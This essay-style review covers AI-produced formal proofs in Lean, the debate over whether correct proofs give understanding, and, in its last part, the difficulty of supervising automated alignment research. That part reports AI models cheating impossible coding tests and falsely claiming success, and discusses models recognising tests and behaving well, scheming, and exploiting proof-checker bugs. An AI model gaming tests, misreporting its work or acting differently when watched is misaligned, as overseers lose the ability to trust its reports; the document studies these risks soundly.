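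The two projects differ in several ways that could explain their results. Browning and colleagues used newer models, ran more than one of them and told them to look for errors in other people's work. In the learning-theory project, an AI agent was judging a project it was taking part in. Neither project tested which of these differences matters.

Venturim and colleagues measured AI judges more directly. They compared 98 definitions and theorems from three papers with the corresponding Lean projects, agreed on the right answers themselves, and then tested two models. When Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled a result fully formalised, it was wrong 17.9% of the time. GPT-6 Sol never made that mistake, but it recognised only 52.4% of the fully formalised results, because it marked results down for harmless differences such as a rounded number. These percentages are rough, as only seven of the 98 items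 were fully formalised. A judge like GPT-6 Sol is safer for someone deciding whether to rely on a theorem, though it leaves more work for people.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), Alpöge posted a four-page note but no conventional paper. The proof was available only as about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib, its main mathematical library, announced that they had full confidence in the proof.

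The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function. For a complex number s with real part greater than 1,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to every other complex number except s = 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, called its "trivial" zeros. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the other zeros have real part ½. If he was right, the number of primes below a given number stays as close as possible to its expected value.

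Mathlib already had a formal version of the Riemann hypothesis. It states that for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is ½. To avoid the hazards described above, the definition uses n + 1 because Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and it excludes s = 1 because the zeta function has a value there in Lean but not in ordinary mathematics.

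The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they checked the proof. They followed four questions from the Xena post, which appeared eight days before Alpöge's announcement.

Experts in Lean and in number theory had already examined Mathlib's definition. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described it sixteen months before the proof appeared.

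**Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and obtained the same exported file, which contains the complete proof in raw form. Compiling can be difficult. When Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to look at the proof, his computer ran out of memory, and he had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores.

Reading the last line of the code isn't enough to tell what it proves, because a familiar name or symbol could have been given a different meaning somewhere in the 17 million lines. The checkers wrote a separate file that states only the Riemann hypothesis and depends only on Mathlib. Two independent programs, comparator and con-leche, then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly that statement.

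Lean's official kernel accepted the proof, as did several independent checkers written in different programming languages. They all checked an exported file, which can't run any code, so nothing hidden in the original files could interfere with them.

The axioms need checking too. Anyone can prove the Riemann hypothesis in one line by adding it as an axiom. Ammanamanchi and colleagues explain that comparator guards against this by allowing only a conservative set of axioms. Lean's standard foundations have three axioms, which Mathlib relies on. Roughly, they let one treat equivalent statements as equal, choose an element from any nonempty collection, and treat related objects as identical.

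Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026, including some in Lean's kernel. People began to wonder whether an AI system might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner had not seen one try unless somebody had asked it to, but he still wrote a proof checker, con-leche. It comes with a formal proof that it can never accept a proof of a false statement. That formal proof assumes standard set theory, so it also answers the concern that Lean's logic might be inconsistent in a way that a 17-million-line proof could depend on.

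With these checks complete, the Riemann hypothesis is a theorem. Confirming this took a day, and mathematicians could do it without understanding how the proof works.

### Why fidelity was easy to settle in this case

The length of the proof made almost no difference to fidelity, because people had to judge only the final statement and the definitions it depends on. Mickus and Petkevičius point out that nobody has to check the intermediate results in a complete proof for fidelity. An intermediate result may be strange or useless, but if the kernel accepts the whole proof, the final theorem still follows.

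That statement fits on a few lines, and its concepts are old. Number theorists have worked with the zeta function since the nineteenth century, so an error in a formal definition would probably contradict something they already know. Loeffler and Stoll also used their definitions of the zeta function and related functions to prove Dirichlet's theorem that there are infinitely many primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, 19, …. A badly wrong definition would probably have prevented that proof.

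It also helped that the formal statement existed before the proof. Neither Alpöge nor Claude wrote it, so it can't have been adjusted to suit what they could prove. If Claude had written both the statement and the proof, the same checks on the proof would have been less reassuring, because a mistake in the statement might have made the proof possible.

### When the definitions are new

Browning and colleagues rated all 207 papers that the *Annals* published over the period by how hard it would be to state their main theorems in Lean. A rating of 1 means that Mathlib already has every definition needed, and a 5 means that writing the missing definitions would be a major research project.

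| Difficulty of stating the theorem | Papers whose statements they formalised |
|---|---|
| 1 | 36 of 40 |
| 2 | 11 of 37 |
| 3 | 3 of 56 |
| 4 | none of 44 |
| 5 | none of 30 |

The rating doesn't measure how difficult the proof is, and some statements rated 1 have extremely long proofs. Mathlib has more than 100,000 definitions, but the table shows that Lean users still can't easily state much of current mathematics. The formalisations covered 8 of 13 papers in combinatorics but none of 16 on Lie groups and other topological groups, so the 11 mistakes came from the easier end of the range. The error rate is probably higher for statements that need many new definitions, because each definition is another place to make a mistake.

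According to Xena, a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize problems, depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that aren't in Mathlib. Anyone who wants to know whether a future Lean proof settles the conjecture will have to check those lines or trust someone who has.

This problem has already arisen with the AI company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of the finite simple groups, the groups from which mathematicians build all other finite groups. The classification lists several infinite families and 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib doesn't define. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library called Tau Ceti. The Xena post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. It describes the existence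 of the proof, which Axiom's system produced, as by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

That evidence helps against only some errors. Suppose the definition of the largest sporadic group, the Monster, described a different group by mistake. The Monster would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no valid proof could exist. But if a definition were too broad and put extra groups on the list, every finite simple group would still be there, and the proof would go through unless the theorem also required every group on the list to be simple. A broad enough definition makes the theorem empty, as Baltzer's definition of a polyhedron did for Euler's formula.

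People or AI auditors can test a definition without reading every line of it. They can use it to derive facts that mathematicians already know. For instance, the smallest sporadic group has 7,920 elements, and a formal proof that the group in the library has the same number would rule out many mistakes. They can also write the definition in two different ways and prove the versions equivalent, or try extreme cases such as 0 and the empty set, where many of the errors in this section occurred. None of these tests proves that a definition captures the informal idea, for the same reason that nobody could prove in the ordinary way that Turing had captured calculability.

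An error in a library matters more than an error in a single paper, because later theorems build on the library. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to formalise mathematics, but warn that a hasty one would probably do lasting damage. Klowden and Tao add that someone could deliberately subvert mathematics by subtly changing key definitions in a library such as Mathlib.

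Tests based on known facts are least useful when a paper introduces a new concept, because there are no earlier theorems for the formal version to reproduce. Reviewers can still ask the author what the concept means, as Browning and colleagues did when a paper was unclear. An AI system that wrote the definition, theorem and proof can answer such questions too, but its answer isn't independent evidence, because the same misunderstanding could produce both a wrong definition and a wrong explanation of it.

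## Whether a correct proof must also give understanding

A formal proof that passes all these checks shows that a theorem is true, but not necessarily why. Dana Moshkovitz, who studies how hard computational problems are, faced this difficulty in October 2026, when OpenAI had just released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. She had worked for many years on the conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The proof had a Lean certificate, but her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the day after the release that apparently no human yet understood it. Moshkovitz told him the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help.

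### The Fields medallists' argument

A month earlier, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem three days before, and, as De Toffoli and Duede (2026) recount in *After Math*, people were already comparing mathematics with chess. The medallists accept that AI can solve major open problems. Their main argument runs as follows:

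1. The primary goal of mathematics is conceptual understanding. Solving problems is a tool for reaching that goal and a proxy for it.
2. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas. Mathematicians then discussed and simplified these ideas until, ideally, students could learn them from a textbook.
3. AI companies now announce solutions in a rush, before anyone has isolated the new ideas or connected them to earlier work.
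4. The number of solved problems is therefore no longer a good measure of progress.

The second premise overstates how reliably a solved problem used to indicate new ideas. Appel and Haken settled the four-colour problem in 1976 mostly by refining older ideas and checking many cases by computer, and Thurston thought people were unhappy with the proof because it gave them so little understanding. So computers had weakened the connection between solutions and new ideas long before 2026, though only for a few problems. The conclusion also depends on how often AI solutions lack usable ideas. If most contained some, counting solved problems would still be a rough guide.

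The declaration gathered more than 7,000 signatures within a week. It also warns of harm to the field, because mathematicians train students on open problems and pass on ideas through talks and conversations, which take time.

### Credit and responsibility

The medallists treat truth as a means to understanding. The earlier Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, ranks truth higher. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites it as naming two purposes of proof, "certainty and understanding". By that standard, a Lean proof that nobody understands still achieves certainty.

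Quanta Magazine's November 2026 article *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* reports that the Leiden Declaration reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs its papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as an author.

Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, says that anyone who proves a theorem must at least explain what they did, including which steps needed new ideas and which were already known. If an earlier author explained an important idea badly, the new paper should explain it better. She argues that OpenAI's preprints fail to do this. Reserving credit for humans makes sense if credit is partly a reward for explaining the proof and answering readers' questions later, but it makes less sense if credit records who found the proof and the person named did little more than run a model.

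### Two replies

Timothy Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign it. *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026) begins with an example that supports the declaration. When he was about eleven, Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by looking at differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 have differences 7, 19, 37, 61. The differences between those numbers are 12, 18, 24, and the next differences are always 6. He found that repeatedly taking differences of nth powers always leads to the constant n! (the product of the numbers from 1 to n). He didn't prove Fermat's theorem, but he understood difference sequences much better when he met them again in class.

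Gowers disagrees with the first premise. Some mathematicians solve problems mainly to understand concepts, while others value concepts mainly because they help solve problems. He thinks it has been good for mathematics to have both kinds, and objects to a declaration that treats only one attitude as right. (He has had early access to OpenAI's models, but says the company has never paid him.) If he is right, an AI solution can give some mathematicians what they wanted to know. He still agrees that there is a crisis, and his account suggests that this is partly because problem-solvers used to develop concepts they needed, and may now need them less.

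Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), on the blog Proofs and Prompts, he argues that what counts as understanding, and even as a valid proof, has always evolved. Mathematicians moved from geometric constructions to symbolic calculation and later to computer-assisted proofs. They accepted the classification of finite simple groups although its proof was too long for any one person to absorb. They also routinely use theorems whose proofs they haven't digested. Nguyen sees AI proofs as the next step, and compares them to satellite navigation, which turned finding one's longitude from a major scientific challenge into an easy task.

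Nguyen is right about the history, but it doesn't show that every change is an improvement. Uniform convergence was an improvement because it explained where Cauchy's argument had failed. The comparison with navigation also leaves out the engineers who maintain the satellites, who understand them even though most users don't. Similarly, a mathematician who uses a theorem without understanding its proof can usually find a colleague who understands it.

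Nguyen calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that understanding can't be separated from usefulness, because people who lack it can't work out what they need to know. Cauchy's theorem illustrates his point. Someone who asked an infallible machine whether a convergent series of continuous functions always has a continuous sum would learn only that the answer is no. Mathematicians needed to understand why the theorem failed before they could ask the useful question, which was what kind of convergence makes the answer yes.

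In a reply in the same blog post, M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters most. But for decades, he says, universities and journals have rewarded mathematicians for producing papers, so it would be strange to blame machines for becoming good at it. This means that mathematicians were already relying on a poor proxy for understanding, though it doesn't refute the medallists' argument.

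### Whether value requires correctness

Weatherall and Wolfson claim, more generally, that a proof has epistemic value if it does what proofs are supposed to do for mathematicians, and that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for this.

A simple example suggests that correctness is not enough. A proof assistant can certify the product of two random hundred-digit numbers, but hardly anyone would learn anything from it. Weatherall and Wolfson require a theorem to be interesting, meaning that mathematicians learn something from it that bears on their goals, and they want the proof to connect the theorem to things mathematicians already understand. They allow that merely knowing a theorem is true can help in proving others. This exception could be large, since many results assume the Riemann hypothesis, for example.

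The case against necessity is weaker. Weatherall and Wolfson concede that any proof mathematicians accept could probably be formalised in some system, but they argue that no single system is compulsory and that mathematicians almost never settle disputes by formalising a controversial proof. The second point is a fair description of past practice, but it applies less well to a proof that first appeared as Lean code, such as Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

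They also argue that incorrect proofs can be valuable. A good test is Poincaré's false claim that a three-dimensional space with the homology of a sphere must be a sphere. He found a counterexample, now called the dodecahedral space, which can be made by gluing each face of a solid dodecahedron to the opposite face after a tenth of a turn. It has the same homology as a sphere, but it contains loops that can't shrink to a point, whereas every loop on a sphere can. Poincaré then asked whether a three-dimensional space in which every loop can shrink to a point must be a sphere. This question became known as the Poincaré conjecture, and work on it and its higher-dimensional versions shaped topology for a century, until Perelman's proof.

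Poincaré's false claim led to more than most correct theorems have, but it was useful because he discovered that it was false. Until then, it could only have misled anyone who relied on it. Weatherall and Wolfson accept that an incorrect proof justifies nothing by itself, and say that the value lies in the whole process of finding, criticising and repairing arguments. The example supports this milder claim, but it doesn't show that a proof can serve its purpose without being correct.

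They apply the same view to AI, writing that a text produced by an AI system is "essentially sterile" until a mathematician engages with it. They accept that AI-written textbooks and lectures could help people as a good teacher does. But they hold that something would be missing even if AI output were indistinguishable from human work, because the system would have proved its theorems for the wrong reasons. This last claim is harder to accept, since a reader could gain the same understanding from the same text whoever wrote it.

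### The "smell" of an argument

Experienced mathematicians form an impression of a proof before they check its steps. Klowden and Tao call this impression the proof's smell. A proof smells good partly because readers can see why the conclusion holds and which steps are most important, which are new and which are routine. This clarity also makes the proof more robust. One wrong sign can invalidate a long calculation, but if the overall strategy is clear, somebody can probably repair the mistake.

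Mathematicians used a proof's smell to judge whether it was likely to be right and what they could learn from it. Lean now checks correctness far better than any expert can by smell, but it doesn't assess how much a proof teaches. Klowden and Tao worry that a model trained only on formal correctness would produce "odorless" proofs, which pass every check but give little insight into the subject. They mention the proofs that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof found for problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, which were correct but had redundant or inexplicable steps.

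### How AI proofs differ from Euclid's

Li and colleagues tried to measure such differences. They asked AI models to prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* and compared the results with Thomas Heath's English translation. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. For each proposition, a model received the statement, the definitions and axioms, and the earlier propositions, but no proofs, and had to list everything it used.

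Li and colleagues then measured the similarity between lists by dividing the number of items on both lists by the number on at least one. For example, the lists A, B, C and B, C, D score 2/4, or 0.5. On average, two Opus proofs of the same proposition scored about 0.68, while an Opus proof and Euclid's scored about 0.37.

| | Euclid (Heath's translation) | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a proof | 314 words | 568 words |
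| Citations to definitions and axioms | 13% | about 40% |
| Average distance back to a cited item | 86 places | 111 places |

The other two models relied on definitions and axioms at least as heavily as Opus, a style Li and colleagues call "building from the ground up". Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer later, more established propositions made almost no difference. When an Opus proof took a different route from Euclid's, Euclid's proof indirectly depended on about half of the extra items Opus cited.

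Proposition 18 of Book V shows the difference. It states that if a is to b as c is to d, then a + b is to b as c + d is to d. Euclid proves this indirectly, by supposing that a + b is to b as c + d is to some x other than d and using three earlier propositions to derive a contradiction. The AI proof uses the definition of equal ratios, by which a is to b as c is to d if, for all whole numbers m and n, ma is greater than, equal to or less than nb exactly when mc is respectively greater than, equal to or less than nd.

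We can reconstruct such an argument in a few lines by comparing m(a + b) with nb. If n is no larger than m, then m(a + b) is greater, and m(c + d) is greater than nd for the same reason. If n is larger than m, subtracting mb from both leaves ma and (n − m)b. By assumption, these compare in the same way as mc and (n − m)d. Adding md to each of the last two gives m(c + d) and nd, so the ratio of a + b to b equals the ratio of c + d to d.

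This argument shows why the proposition holds. It also avoids a gap in Euclid's proof, which assumes that a suitable x exists without proving it. So a proof from first principles doesn't necessarily give less understanding, at least when it is short.

The study is limited evidence about AI proofs in general. The figure of 0.68 compares runs of one model, although proofs by different AI models were also generally closer to each other than to Euclid's. The human side consists of a single book, so the study can't show how similar proofs by two human authors would be. Heath often leaves basic definitions and axioms uncited, which explains some of the gap between 13% and 40%, but the AI proofs still reached further back when Li and colleagues counted only citations of propositions. They suggest that these habits make proofs harder to read, but they didn't test this on readers.

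### An AI proof that experts understood

In 2009 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that certain polynomials always have an influential input. These polynomials take n inputs, each 0 or 1, and have values between 0 and 1. The influence of an input is the average squared change in the value when that input flips. The conjecture is that if such a polynomial has degree d and variance above a fixed positive number, some input has an influence of at least 1 divided by a polynomial in d, however large n is.

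The conditions of low degree and large variance both matter. The average of n inputs has degree 1, and each input has influence 1/n², but the variance, 1/(4n), also shrinks as n grows. A majority vote keeps a large variance while each input's influence shrinks, but its degree grows with n.

The conjecture matters because the chance that a quantum algorithm answers "yes" is a polynomial in the input bits, with a degree at most twice the number of times the algorithm reads them. If such a polynomial always has an influential bit, an ordinary algorithm can keep reading the most influential one until little uncertainty is left. For yes-or-no questions, a quantum computer would then have at most a polynomial advantage in the number of reads on most inputs.

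The Quantum Insider reported in November 2026 that an AI research system run by the startup Physical Superintelligence had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, reports that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have read and understood it. The certificate was still useful because it let readers concentrate on the proof's ideas instead of on whether it was correct. An earlier attempted proof, which Aaronson had written about in 2019, turned out to be wrong.

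The Unique Games proof also came from an AI system and had a Lean certificate, so neither fact determines whether people will understand a proof. The comparison is not quite fair, because Moshkovitz had spent only a day with the Unique Games paper. Some of her complaints were about the writing, which someone could fix. She found many citations irrelevant, and when she asked GPT-6 Astra for a clear statement of what one part achieved, it had to combine claims from all over the paper. But the proof also relies on a recursive construction that, according to Aaronson, she called "alien craziness", and better writing might not make that construction easier to understand. She still suspected that a more natural proof existed.

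### Testing whether anyone understands a proof

Tao divides mathematical problem-solving into generating a proof, verifying it and digesting it. Lean handles much of the verification. The talk *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI* suggests a practical test for digestion, which is whether a human can give a talk on the proof and take questions. Tao expects AI to solve some problems people care about with proofs that fail this test.

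The questions matter most, because a speaker can memorise a proof. Good questions ask how far the argument extends. For example, a listener could ask whether Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes also works for primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, such as 3, 7 and 11. It does, with a small change. If we multiply any finite list of such primes together, multiply the result by 4 and subtract 1, we get a number that also leaves remainder 3. This number can't be a product only of primes that leave remainder 1, so it must have a prime factor that leaves remainder 3. That factor isn't on the list, because none of the listed primes divides the number.

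The same trick fails for primes that leave remainder 1. If we start from 5, the natural choice is 4 × 5 + 1 = 21, which is 3 × 7, and both factors leave remainder 3. Someone who understands the first argument can explain that the second fails because two numbers with remainder 3 have a product with remainder 1. An advantage of this kind of test is that other people, or Lean, can check the new result.

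Simplifying a proof is a less reliable test of understanding. The 1997 proof of the four-colour theorem was simpler than Appel and Haken's and easier to verify, but it still had far too many cases for a person to follow. Teaching is a better test. The medallists' ideal of a textbook that any graduate student can use is a high standard, and a proof may take decades to meet it.

Klowden and Tao still regard the ability to explain and defend a proof as a marker of understanding, but ask what would follow if AI systems passed such tests too. The tests would still be useful for checking whether the people who take them understand a proof. If an AI system explained its proof well enough for its readers to pass these tests, that would answer much of the medallists' complaint.

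Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving a new and compelling "motivated explanation" academic credit similar to the credit for solving an open problem. This would partly answer Doğan's objection that institutions reward the wrong things. It would also require hiring committees to judge explanations, and they are likely to disagree about those more than about whether a theorem has a proof.

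### Protecting problems that teach something

Mathematicians could also try to keep some problems for people to learn from. In September 2026, Tao compared good open problems to drinking water in a country surrounded by sea. Anyone can invent a new problem, such as finding a particular, very distant digit of π, but most of these problems teach nobody anything. In the same thread, Tao wrote that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it. This gives researchers a reason to hide promising ideas.

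A few days earlier he had suggested that it might become necessary to put some classes of problems off-limits to automated solvers and open others to them. He admitted that this would be hard to enforce, but pointed out that social pressure discourages people from spoiling the endings of films. Muffett, in *Douglas Adams in 1978 predicted Terence Tao’s role as Vroomfondel*, quotes the post and compares it to a trade union defending its members' jobs. That criticism would be fair if the only aim were to protect careers, but the limits could also protect what people learn by working on a problem. Gowers learned from one he never solved, and a published solution might have ended his attempt early.

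Tao has also proposed that AI companies compete to be the first to announce a new mathematical insight instead of a solution. This would reward what the medallists say they want without forbidding anything. Choosing a winner would be difficult, because a company can use Lean to show that it has solved a problem, but no program can certify that an idea is a new insight.

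## Research with no agreed test of success

In philosophy and parts of AI alignment, no program can certify an answer the way Lean can certify a proof. People have to judge the work themselves, and experts often disagree. AI systems already do some alignment research, so overseers need to know how reliable these judgments are.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, sort research tasks using a distinction from Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. A crisp task has clear evaluation criteria, so people can verify success and experts reliably agree about it. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are both crisp tasks. A fuzzy task, such as working out what a research paper implies, has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether someone has done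 it well.

Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Hardly anyone could write down exact rules for recognising a bus in a photograph, but people who look at the photograph will agree on whether it shows one, and they will be right. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise if human judgment about it is also systematically flawed. For example, researchers sometimes deliberately train a small model to misbehave and test whether they can detect the misbehaviour. They then have to decide how much they can infer from the result about a much more capable model that nobody trained that way.

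Adding more reviewers usually helps if their mistakes are unrelated, because the mistakes tend to cancel out, but if they all make the same systematic mistake, a larger panel will only be more confident in it.

Mathematics has fuzzy tasks too, such as judging whether the definition of Martin-Löf randomness captures what people mean by "random". Whether a theorem follows from that definition, by contrast, is a crisp question.

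### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided research into three kinds:

- **Raising a number.** Researchers try to improve a score, such as how efficiently a model trains.
- **Normal science.** Researchers test hypotheses by experiment, as in biology. Somebody has to interpret the results, but further experiments can expose a bad interpretation.
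- **Conceptual research.** Neither experiments nor formal methods help much, so people can judge the work only by thinking about it. Philosophy and long-range forecasting are his main examples.

Carlsmith classifies research by how people can evaluate it, not by the kind of thinking that produced it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense because physicists could test its predictions.

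One reader replied that ordinary science depends on conceptual thinking more than the essay suggests. The reader had found two figures for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb a chemical signal, about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. Repeating both experiments would only confirm both numbers. The reader thought one experiment had instead measured how long the chemical takes to clear the gap between the cells. Carlsmith agreed that noticing this takes conceptual thinking, but pointed out that an experiment can probably test the explanation once someone has suggested it.

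Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thought the three categories were a distraction and that all that matters is how easy it is to verify progress. Scientists with good judgment often see the answer early, from indirect evidence, and then gather more direct evidence until other scientists have to accept it, as happened with plate tectonics. Philosophers have no such means of forcing agreement, so, Byrnes says, bad philosophical ideas live forever. That is too strong, because most philosophers gave up the definition of knowledge as justified true belief after Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963. But they have not agreed on a replacement, which supports a weaker version of his claim.

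Carlsmith accepted that ease of verification is what ultimately matters, but he wanted to know what makes some work easier to verify. He considered experiments and formal methods among the most important factors. Byrnes's single scale is enough for an overseer who only has to decide how far to trust a result. Carlsmith's categories are more useful to someone who wants to make the result easier to trust, because they show which tool is missing. A question can also move from one category to another, as the Entscheidungsproblem did once "effective procedure" was defined exactly.

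The discussion of the essay also raised a problem for an overseer who asks an AI system whether a paper is missing an important idea. If the system names one, the overseer can usually check whether it matters, but if the system reports that nothing is missing, the overseer has nothing to check. Carlsmith replied that other fields have the same problem. When an AI system is asked for a better model design, nobody can verify that it has offered the best one it could find, but people can still measure whether its suggestion works.

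### How research could mislead without any intent to deceive

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps researchers study the next.

The researchers and agents together produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal). If the probability is high enough, the company deploys the model, which then helps to assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming themselves, and argue that the assessment could still be badly wrong.

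Researchers can't safely put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and see whether it does, so they rely on proxies such as honesty tests, tools that read a model's internal activity, and experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge what the proxies imply about the property researchers care about, and that judgment is hard to supervise. People who want to make a model more capable have an easier job, since they can usually train it, measure the result on a benchmark and try again.

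Training adds a second problem, because AI agents learn partly from human approval, and people sometimes approve incorrect work. Suppose an agent's reports contain 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch nine in ten of the obvious errors but only one in ten of the subtle ones. In total, they catch 50 errors and miss 50. If training then removes all the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones, reviewers catch 5 and miss 45. The errors they catch have fallen by 90 per cent, but the errors they miss have fallen by only 10 per cent. Anyone who judged the agent by its known errors would greatly overestimate the improvement.

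AI agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that tests a model for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model could read the name and behave well because of it. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake. Models can pick up much subtler clues about who wrote a text, so they might recognise a test in ways a reviewer would never check. Agents also produce work quickly, which puts reviewers under pressure to read faster.

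Scientists in other fields make similar errors and later correct them. Bowkis and colleagues mention the aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed light waves travelled through. They say the idea lacked supporting evidence, but this understates the case for it, since every other known wave needed a medium. Experiments and Einstein's theory eventually led physicists to abandon it. Psychologists, whose hypotheses are harder to test, correct their errors less reliably. In alignment, a company that trusted an overoptimistic assessment might deploy a dangerous model before anyone found the mistake.

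There is some evidence that AI models misreport their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. But people caught these cases, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. Their argument is a reason to expect some errors that every reviewer misses, but it doesn't show how common they are, because nobody can count them directly.

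### Ten papers that share an assumption

Even if every paper is sound, people can combine them badly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming. Their example has no numbers, but adding simple ones shows how much a hidden connection between the papers can matter.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model is bad. Each paper is certain to be favourable if the model is good, and has a 50% chance of being favourable if the model is bad. All ten turn out favourable. If the papers are independent, a bad model would achieve this with probability (½)¹⁰, or 1/1,024. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model is bad is now

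(0.2 × 1/1,024) ÷ (0.2 × 1/1,024 + 0.8) ≈ 0.00024,

which is about 0.02%.

Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same theory of how AI models behave. The theory has a 10% chance of being false, and if it is false, all ten papers will look favourable even for a bad model. If it is true, the papers are independent as before. A bad model then gets ten favourable papers with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/1,024, or about 0.101, and the result is

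(0.2 × 0.101) ÷ (0.2 × 0.101 + 0.8) ≈ 0.025.

The chance that the model is bad is about 2.5%, a hundred times higher than before, even though the ten papers report the same results.

| Favourable papers | Chance the model is bad, if the papers are independent | Chance the model is bad, if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 12% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.5% |
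| 20 | 0.00002% | 2.4% |

The assumption hardly matters when there is only one paper, but it accounts for almost all the remaining risk when there are many. More papers that rely on it cannot bring the risk below about 2.4%. A single favourable paper that didn't rely on it would halve the risk.

Overseers can easily spot two papers that use the same measuring technique. Other connections are harder to find. AI agents may share weights, training data and the biases of the system that scored their work during training, and human reviewers may share biases of their own. Three papers can be connected even when no two of them are, like the three terms in Liu and Meng's example whose sum is always even. Connections can also appear suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every paper based on the assumption that it couldn't would fail at once.

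Instead of combining hundreds of papers, an overseer could ask an AI agent to pick the most important few. The assessment would then depend on the agent's judgment about which papers matter, which is also hard to supervise.

### Whether to automate the experiments first

Carlsmith's 2025 essay had already been more hopeful. He thinks much alignment research resembles ordinary experimental science, where people have a decent record of judging results. Companies will also have commercial reasons to make AI systems good at biology, physics and computer science, and to solve the evaluation problems in those fields. AI systems could therefore automate experimental alignment research first. Researchers could then use the results, such as better tests and a better understanding of what models learn from training, to evaluate the remaining conceptual work.

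He is cautiously optimistic that people can build trustworthy AI systems as good as the best human alignment researchers without any major conceptual advance that experiments can't test. But he doesn't expect the remaining work to be easy. Some of it still looks like philosophy, where people have a worse record, and he thinks it very possible that AI systems will automate capabilities research more easily than alignment research.

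Carlsmith differs from Bowkis and colleagues mainly on how much fuzzy judgment the experimental work already contains. They point out that even an automated search for bad behaviour involves many small decisions, such as which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to interpret what the model did. Carlsmith's order of work is sensible if experiments usually expose bad decisions like these, but otherwise the first stage will pass its errors on to the second. Several experiments in 2026 tested how well AI systems make such decisions.

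### Whether AI models can judge research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Because there were no correct answers to use, it compared the models' choices with the preferences of experienced researchers.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 questions. One question was why a model's defences scored well in tests but failed against new attacks. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. For each question, four of them rated its three proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair.

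| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

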